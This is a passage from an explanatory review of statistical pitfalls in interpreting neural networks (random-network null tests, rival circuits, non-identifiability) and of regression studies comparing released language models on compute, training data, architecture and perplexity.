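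It doesn't help with the second part of the demonstration, which used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activity. A probe on the random BERT predicted sentiment better than guessing because random layers scramble a sentence but preserve much of the information about which words it contains. The probe can therefore learn that "terrible" usually means a bad review.

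The right comparison is therefore with random networks, not with guessing. If B random networks go through the same analysis, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With B = 100 random networks, a trained network that beats them all has a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven random networks match it, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is not significant at the 5% level. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if the trained network beats them all, so the test is practical for many methods.

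*The Dead Salmons* applies this test to three probes, each time with 100 random networks:

- Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of the trained BERT. In no layer did they score significantly higher than probes on random networks, although the advantage grew in later layers.
- Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat the random networks only in BERT's middle layers.
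- Probes for the latitude and longitude of places used Pythia-160m. They explained about 45% of the variation from the embeddings alone, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. Random layers on top of the trained embeddings reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers raised it slightly, so the last ones clearly beat the random layers.

Despite the sentiment result, BERT may have learned something about sentiment, since a test can miss a real difference. But a probe's accuracy alone is poor evidence of learning, because much of what the probe detects was already in the words.

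### Readable features without training

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. To score a feature, they asked a large language model to describe it from texts that activate it. They then gave the language model other texts with some tokens marked, and it used the description to judge whether the right tokens were marked.

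As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model random numbers instead of embeddings, with new numbers each time a token appeared, so the activity had no consistent relation to the text. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to guessing. For the smallest models, random weights scored noticeably lower than trained ones.

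A description of a feature can easily score high if the feature responds to a single word. For example, if a feature is active only on "river", the description "the word river" is perfect. Heap and colleagues therefore used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but not in random models.

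The autoencoders may thus have described the random networks correctly, since a random network passes on information about its input. But a high score is not evidence that a feature came from training.

### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Researchers use probes and autoencoders only to observe a network, but in causal abstraction they also intervene on it. A researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable and looks for activity in the network that plays the same role. For example, the network might be given the text "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" to complete. The algorithm's variable might record whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Kristi is the second, so the answer is Juana. If the researcher replaces the matching activity with activity from a text in which the first person is the giver, the answer should change to Kristi.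 Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

The variable may be spread over many units, so the method first learns an alignment map, which converts the activity into new coordinates, with some reserved for the variable. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a limit, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activity. A flexible enough map can then identify the exact inputs from the activity, calculate the algorithm's answer itself and insert activity that produces it, although the researcher attributes that calculation to the network.

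The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but this assumption hardly mattered in experiments. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. On a small untrained network, a non-linear map reached over 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. On the task with names, non-linear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights. The two smallest models can't do this task even after full training.

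Two further results show how to detect the problem. Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-weight model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training. The non-linear map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names.

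*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support for allowing only linear maps. It reports that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causal variable in a non-linear form, though small recurrent networks can. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can find false variables, by combining a direction that matters with one that has no effect.

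Suppose that a model's activity along one direction is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, and that this value controls the verb. Along a second direction, the activity is −2 for male subjects and 2 for female ones, and nothing later in the model uses this value. A map can treat the diagonal between these two directions as a single variable. If we take a singular male subject, (−1, −2), and replace its position along the diagonal with that of a singular female subject, (−1, 2), both numbers increase by 2. The result is (1, 0), so the verb becomes plural. The subject's gender seems to control the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

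### Many explanations of one logic gate

Even when a network really does perform a task, several explanations may fit it. XOR is a logic gate that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This small network computes it with four ReLU units:

| A | B | h₁ = max(0, A − B) | h₂ = max(0, B − A) | h₃ = max(0, A + B) | h₄ = max(0, A + B − 1) | Output: ½h₁ + ½h₂ + ½h₃ − h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
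| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Any output above 0.25 counts as a 1. Without h₃ and h₄, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are all correct. The remaining circuit computes "A without B, or B without A". Removing h₁ and h₂ instead gives the same outputs, but the remaining circuit computes "at least one, but not both". The two circuits share no units and use different algorithms, yet both are perfectly accurate.

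A single circuit can also have several interpretations. In the second circuit, h₃ detects whether at least one input is on, and h₄ detects whether both are. The output could mean "h₃ is on and h₄ is off" or "h₃ and h₄ differ". These descriptions disagree only when h₄ is on and h₃ is off, which never happens.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such rivals in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then searched in two ways:

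1. They tested every possible circuit on its own. For each one that was always right, they listed every consistent way to label its units as logic gates. There were 85 such circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.
2. They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where the algorithm's intermediate steps could be located. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 different ways altogether, each with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

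Further experiments varied the number of units per hidden layer from two to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

These totals overstate the disagreement, because some of the rival explanations differ only in situations that never arise. Others, like the two circuits in the table, attribute the computation to different units. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the candidates to one explanation either.

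Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate, so the surplus of explanations doesn't depend on training. These cases differ from the dead salmon because a random network that computes a gate must do so somehow, and an explanation of how it does so can be correct.

### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers can't search a large network exhaustively, but they can look for counterexamples. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that solves the task with names, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit scored the right name higher every time.

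Chen and colleagues conclude that the intact model contains many mechanisms for the task, each able to perform it alone. One of their results makes this doubtful. When they removed only the first circuit, the model chose the right name 46% of the time, no better than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. The second circuit apparently works only if it has the 96 connections it shares with the first, or if some of the other 30,000 are switched off. The search may have assembled working circuits that the full model doesn't use in that form.

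In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) changed the activity of 12 chosen neurons and kept the rest of the model running. The model was given two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar and whose intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz then set the 12 neurons to the activity they had on a different question, whose answer is Simba. In three models with one to two billion weights, this usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did.

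Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, as few as four neurons were enough in one model, and seven and eight in the others. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened more often when the model was less confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results.

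Researchers disagree about whether different circuits amount to different mechanisms. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that reasonable changes to the analysis produced circuits that were not interchangeable. It also cites a study in which structurally different circuits carried out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work on a seven-billion-weight Llama model in which several interchangeable pathways wrote the answer at the same time.

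### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons* separates four problems that people often group together as fragility:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the particular sample, random seed or settings. The salmon is an example, and so is a finding cited by *Certified Circuits* (2026), in which the circuits from one popular method changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts.
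- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted type fits badly, for instance when a linear map has to describe a variable that a network stores non-linearly.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as in the XOR network.
- **A mismatch between measurement and claim.** A probe that detects sentiment shows that the information is present, which is different from showing that the network computes or uses it.

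Yavuz found another mismatch. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Giving the chosen neurons their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, though the first result had made them seem to hold knowledge about capitals. Like the super weight's activation in Llama-7B, their activity was nearly constant, so there was no sign that it carried information about any particular city.

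More data and proper corrections reduce estimation error, and null tests expose many mismatches, but none of these solves non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons* considers non-identifiability the deeper problem and traces it to two sources.

Underspecification means that the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations. It mainly affects methods based only on observation, such as probes and input attribution. The proposed remedy is to restrict which explanations are accepted, for example by allowing only simple probes. This works only if the assumption behind the restriction is true of the network.

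Overdetermination means that the network itself contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behavior. It mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery, and the remedy is to use more varied interventions. *The Dead Salmons* illustrates overdetermination with a network that copies its input X to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Circuits with only A, only B, or both all reproduce every output. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because the two single-unit circuits are the same size.

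Suppose we set A to 1 while X is 0. The network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units. More interventions can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly. It is obvious which interventions to try in this example, but in a large model, backup pathways may work only for some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them. Interchange interventions are a step towards ruling out rival explanations, but all 159 of the rivals that Méloux and colleagues found with their second method had passed them.

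### One true mechanism or a useful model

Realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm and that an explanation should identify it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) provides a theory of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, and warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to the model's internal workings. Pragmatists treat an explanation as a simplified model and judge it by whether it helps people predict and control the network. They can accept several explanations at once. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

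*The Dead Salmons* sides with the pragmatists but sets requirements for both camps. Realists need evidence that singles out one algorithm, so non-identifiability is a more serious problem for them. Pragmatists still need null tests, because an explanation can do well on a practical benchmark and still do no better than one taken from a random network. They also can't assume that explanations are useful. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behavior, and finds that none meets all three criteria.

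Realists and pragmatists would often run the same experiment. Someone who knew only the first XOR circuit could predict all the network's answers but would wrongly expect it to fail without h₁ and h₂. A realist would call that explanation incomplete, and a pragmatist would call it unreliable for predicting ablations. Both would prefer one that includes all four units. They disagree only when rival explanations make the same predictions for every possible intervention. The realist must then admit that the evidence can't show which is true, while the pragmatist thinks no question remains.

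Comparing two networks may not require choosing a single description of either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models share an interpretation without first stating what it is. Two interpretations count as equivalent under this approach if every possible implementation of one is equivalent to every possible implementation of the other. If such a test worked on large models, it could help show whether one network outperforms another because it uses a different mechanism or because it carries out the same mechanism more accurately.

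## Statistical comparisons of released language models

Retraining with one factor changed is the most direct way to find out why one network outperforms another, but it takes too much compute for large language models. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, trained models with 460 million weights on 10 billion tokens, using about 48 GPU-hours per run. Training compute grows with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so at the same rate a model of Chinchilla's size would take about a million GPU-hours. Testing every combination of three values for each of five factors would take 243 such runs.

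Researchers compare models that developers have already released. They use regression to fit a formula that predicts each model's score from facts such as its size and the amount of text it trained on. This costs little and covers models that no university could afford to train. But the evidence is observational, so the estimates may be confounded.

### What size and amount of text leave out

Liu and colleagues collected 92 open models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion weights. They included only transformers trained from scratch, not fine-tuned versions. For each model they recorded the architecture and the make-up of the training data, such as the shares of web pages, code and books.

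Many developers don't publish what shares of their training data are web text, code and books. To estimate these shares, Liu and colleagues had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and used another language model to sort the texts by type. For models with known training data, the share of web text in their output had a correlation of 0.92 with the share in the data. The correlation was 0.68 for code and only 0.37 for books.

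They then built two predictors for each benchmark. One used only the number of weights and tokens. For the other, they started with these and added features one at a time, each time choosing the feature that most reduced the prediction error. The table gives the average error in percentage points on models left out of the fitting.

| Benchmark | Always guessing the median | Weights and tokens | Architecture and data added | Reduction from adding them |
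|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 28% |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 13.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 16% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 16% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 14% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 11% |

The extra features lowered the prediction error on every benchmark, by between 3% and 28%. The number of weights and the number of training tokens still accounted for most of the total reduction in error. On ARC Challenge, those two lowered it by almost 9 points, and the extra features lowered it by another 0.7.

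Even these reductions are probably slightly too large. Liu and colleagues chose the extra features by their effect on the error for the same 92 models, and the best of several dozen useless features would also lower that error slightly by chance. They tested significance by reshuffling those models 50 times, which shows that the result doesn't depend on how they split the data, but not that it would hold for new models.

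The share of code in the training data was among the most influential features. Models with more than 20–25% code did better on HumanEval and worse on benchmarks of ordinary language, and 15–25% seemed the best compromise. Models that wrote more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Liu and colleagues found these patterns with Shapley values, which divide the predictor's output among its input features. The values describe how the predictor uses the share of code. They may not show the effect of code itself, because a developer who uses a lot of code may also make other choices that hurt performance on ordinary language.

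### New training runs as a check

Liu and colleagues ran training runs with 460-million-weight models to try to settle this for two of the findings. They trained four models that differed only in the share of code in their training data and measured each model's loss on the correct answers.

| Share of code | Lambada | Winogrande | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.406 | 3.944 | 1.533 |
| 20% | 3.419 | 3.989 | 1.350 |
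| 25% | 3.426 | 3.966 | 1.331 |
| 30% | 3.426 | 3.967 | 1.331 |

Going from 10% to 25% code raised the typical probability of each correct token in HumanEval by about 22% (e^0.202 ≈ 1.22) and lowered the probability of the right word in Lambada by about 2%. Results on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, changed irregularly. More code therefore improves coding in these models, with most of the improvement reached by 20% code, and makes performance on ordinary language slightly worse.

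This is evidence of cause and effect, but it comes from one random seed per mixture, and the runs stopped a tenth of the way through their planned training. Liu and colleagues had also predicted that about 8% code would be best for ordinary language alone, but none of the four models had less than 10% code, so they didn't test this.

The check on web text was inconclusive. With 30%, 50% and 90% web text, accuracy on TruthfulQA was 28.9%, 28.4% and 28.0%. Accuracy fell as the share of web text rose, as predicted, but the benchmark has 817 questions, so the best and worst models differ by only about seven answers. On a second measure, based on loss, the model with 50% web text did best.

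### Small effects of architecture

Architectural choices unrelated to size had only minor effects in the regressions. Publication bias could distort such estimates. For example, a new design might raise scores by 3 points half the time and lower them by 3 points the other half. If developers release only the successes, the design will appear to add 3 points in a comparison of released models, even though it has no effect on average.

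Liu and colleagues checked for a milder form of this bias, in which noisy estimates get attention because they happen to be large. They estimated each design's advantage on about six benchmarks, adjusting for the number of weights and tokens, and then looked at how the estimates varied with their standard errors. If the noisiest estimates are also the largest, extending the trend to a standard error of zero gives a corrected value. The corrected advantages were 1.5 points for rotary position embeddings (a way of encoding word order), 2.3 for RMSNorm (a simplified kind of normalization), and 3.4 (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 6.3) for grouped-query attention, in which attention heads share some of their calculations.

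The correction can't account for models that were never released, and it doesn't adjust for release date. All three designs are more common in recent models, which also tend to have better training data, so even these modest advantages may be overestimated.

Comparing released models is a poor way to find large effects of architecture, because nearly all of them are similar transformers. In *Language Modeling by Language Models*, Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) had AI agents invent more unusual architectures and trained 1,062 of them, with 14 million to 350 million weights each. The best designs beat established ones on six of nine benchmarks. An experiment like this avoids the confounding that affects comparisons of released models, but only with models far smaller than the leading ones.

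### Splitting scores between compute, date and developer

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether leading developers owe their results to scale or to better methods. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and fitted

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε.

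Here y is a model's score corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute, calculated as 6 × weights × tokens. The term δ is the same for all models released in the same period, so it represents progress shared by the whole field. The term ν is the same for all models from one developer, and ε is the part of an individual model's score that the other terms don't explain.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a right answer. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute raises a score of 10% to about 20%, or a score of 50% to about 69%. Any other effect on the log-odds is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(effect/β). At equal compute, models from the last of three periods scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

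Mertens and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the variation in scores between the terms.

| Models | Compute | Developer and shared progress | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| 122 from ten major developers | 45% | 19% | 36% |

Yet they also attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. The next table breaks down this rise. It does the same for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%, which were Google's Flan-UL2 at first and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later.

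| Change in log-odds due to | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute alone accounts for more than the whole rise.

Both figures can be right because they concern different comparisons. Among models from the major developers, the gap between an efficient model (at the 90th percentile) and an inefficient one (at the 10th) is equivalent to a 41-fold difference in compute, or about 1.3 in log-odds. A tenfold difference in compute adds only 0.8, so unexplained differences in efficiency can easily decide which of two such models scores higher. GPT-4.5 has about 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B in this dataset, which adds 2.9 and outweighs all other differences between them.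 The 32% is an average over many comparisons of both kinds.

### How solid the frontier figure is

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of 10^27.6 operations. If that estimate is ten times too high, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1, and the odd-looking −1.3 for the individual model shrinks to −0.5. GPT-4.5 may have been an inefficient model, or the compute estimate may be wrong.

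There is some reason to doubt the estimate. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), by the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate his company's training compute. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. That limit is a fortieth of the figure for GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. McCandlish credits many recent gains to better algorithms.

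Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without any estimates of this kind. The best model at the end was then DeepSeek V3, with a score of 73.2%. In log-odds, this is 1.84 higher than Llama 2 70B's score, and compute accounts for 1.5 of the difference, or about 80%. (Their table gives the total as 2.5, which doesn't match the two scores.) Compute remains the largest factor up to March 2025. They left out ten reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, because the data don't include the compute spent on answering. Adding them made progress at the frontier less dependent on scale, though compute was still the largest factor.

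### What a developer effect contains

Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft gets 60.5 times as much from its compute as small developers do, Nvidia slightly more, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. The factor for OpenAI is about 10, but two standard errors either way give a range from about a fifth to several hundred, so the data can't show whether OpenAI is more efficient than a small developer. The same is true of Anthropic and xAI. The developer effects are clear only for companies that release many small open models.

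Some of this efficiency comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, the teacher. The formula for C leaves out the teacher's compute. Nvidia says it made Minitron 4B, for example, by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and then training what was left to imitate the original. The original had trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 operations. Minitron 4B is listed at 10^21.4 operations, a fiftieth of Flan-UL2's compute, but including the original brings the total to roughly six times Flan-UL2's.

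Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Microsoft's Phi models learned partly from text written by other language models, and the compute used for those models isn't in the total either. Mertens and colleagues count teacher models as one possible ingredient of a company's "secret sauce", which is fair when comparing companies' ability to build good small models. But Microsoft's training methods would not necessarily produce the same result from scratch with a sixtieth of the compute.

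The 41-fold spread is harder to interpret, because it remains after the regression accounts for developer, period and compute. Mertens and colleagues suggest experimentation, specialisation, fine-tuning and changes in a company's methods over time as possible causes. Errors in the compute figures would also add to the spread. On a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems the spread was 186-fold, perhaps because only some developers focused on mathematics.

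Benchmark questions that leak into the training data also raise a model's score without adding compute. The regression would attribute the gain to shared progress if leaks affected most recent models, to the developer if one company was careless, and to the individual model otherwise.

### Factors that move together

Suppose every developer released one model a year, each with ten times the compute of the last, and scores rose by 1 in log-odds each year. The rise could come entirely from compute, entirely from better methods, or from any mixture of the two, and no regression could separate their effects. Regressions on real data can separate them only because there are exceptions to this pattern, such as small recent models. The compute figures for these models can be the most misleading, as with Minitron 4B.

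The estimates depend on which models are included. Ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79 in the full set, 1.10 in the smaller half of the major developers' models and 0.47 in the larger half. GPT-4.5 and Llama 2 70B are both large models, and with a slope of 0.47, the extra compute accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5 log-odds between them, or about two-thirds. With the full-set slope, it accounts for more than the whole difference. The estimate of shared progress also falls, from a factor of 7.5 in compute to about 2.2, when only the major developers' models are included, and the smaller figure isn't statistically distinguishable from no progress.

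The 809 models also provide less independent evidence than their number implies, because most entries on the leaderboard that supplied the data are modified versions of other entries. Mertens and colleagues found token counts for 211 base models, which underlie 770 of the entries, and gave each modified version the same count as its base. They ran no training experiments, so their findings on developer effects and compute's share at the frontier lack the experimental support that exists for the effect of code in training data on coding performance.

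### Which advances made training more efficient

Epoch AI, a research group, has also used statistics on frontier models to divide their gains between compute and better software. This division doesn't show which software improvements mattered. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) investigated this by removing important innovations from small models one at a time. An earlier regression had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The innovations tested together accounted for a factor of less than 10, and others described in the literature contributed less than another factor of 10, which left most of the estimated gain unexplained.

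They then trained models at several sizes and found that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, an older design for processing text, grows with compute. Most of the other innovations they tested saved about the same fraction of compute at every size. When they extrapolated the growing advantage to the scale of leading models, the total came to 6,930, most of it from the switch to transformers. This estimate relies on extending a trend well beyond the models they trained.

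If they are right, there is no single answer to how much progress came from compute and how much from algorithms, because an advance like the transformer helps more when more compute is available. Mertens and colleagues assume in their regression that shared progress multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. They tested this by letting the effect of compute differ between periods. The effect was somewhat larger in later periods, as expected if the advantage grows with compute, but the standard errors were larger than the differences, so the test was too weak to rule out either a constant or a growing advantage.

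The result also changes how to interpret the small effects of architecture in released models. Almost all of those models are transformers, so comparisons among them mostly leave out the architectural change that mattered most.

### Whether lower loss means higher scores

Scaling laws predict loss, while these regressions predict benchmark scores. Lower loss usually goes with higher scores, but the relation is looser than the smooth curves for loss suggest. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely.

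Liu and colleagues found similar differences between benchmarks. Their power law in weights and tokens explained 85% of the variation in GSM8K scores, 61% in HumanEval scores and 29% in TruthfulQA scores, which seemed to fall and then rise as models grew.

The question became practical in November 2026, when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress for AI developers. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss doesn't depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards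 a model for succeeding at tasks such as solving problems and writing code.

The table shows Kaplan's examples, as reported in Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) and in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The score combines results on many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
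| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

Models with equal loss can therefore have very different scores, and GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. Lorica attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. This is very likely right, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because o1 and o3 also use much more compute on each answer.

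Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much capability improved independently of loss in a larger group of 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The study predicts each model's capability score from its release date and its perplexity after pretraining, which together explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. About half of the progress thus came from something other than better prediction of text. Release date reflects everything that changed over those 18 months, so the regression can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and leaked test questions.

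The text used to measure perplexity could also matter. OpenAI used code from its own codebase, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Critics pointed out that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code more than on other text. Ivanov measured perplexity on web pages, code and a mixture of other texts, all newer than the models' training data, and got nearly the same result with each. The choice of text is therefore a minor concern for the 19 open models, but it could still matter for OpenAI's.

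Another of Kaplan's three objections, according to 凤凰网科技, is that a developer could make a model's loss worse while barely affecting its abilities. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Perplexity, like the weight norm of a ReLU network, can rise a great deal while performance hardly changes.
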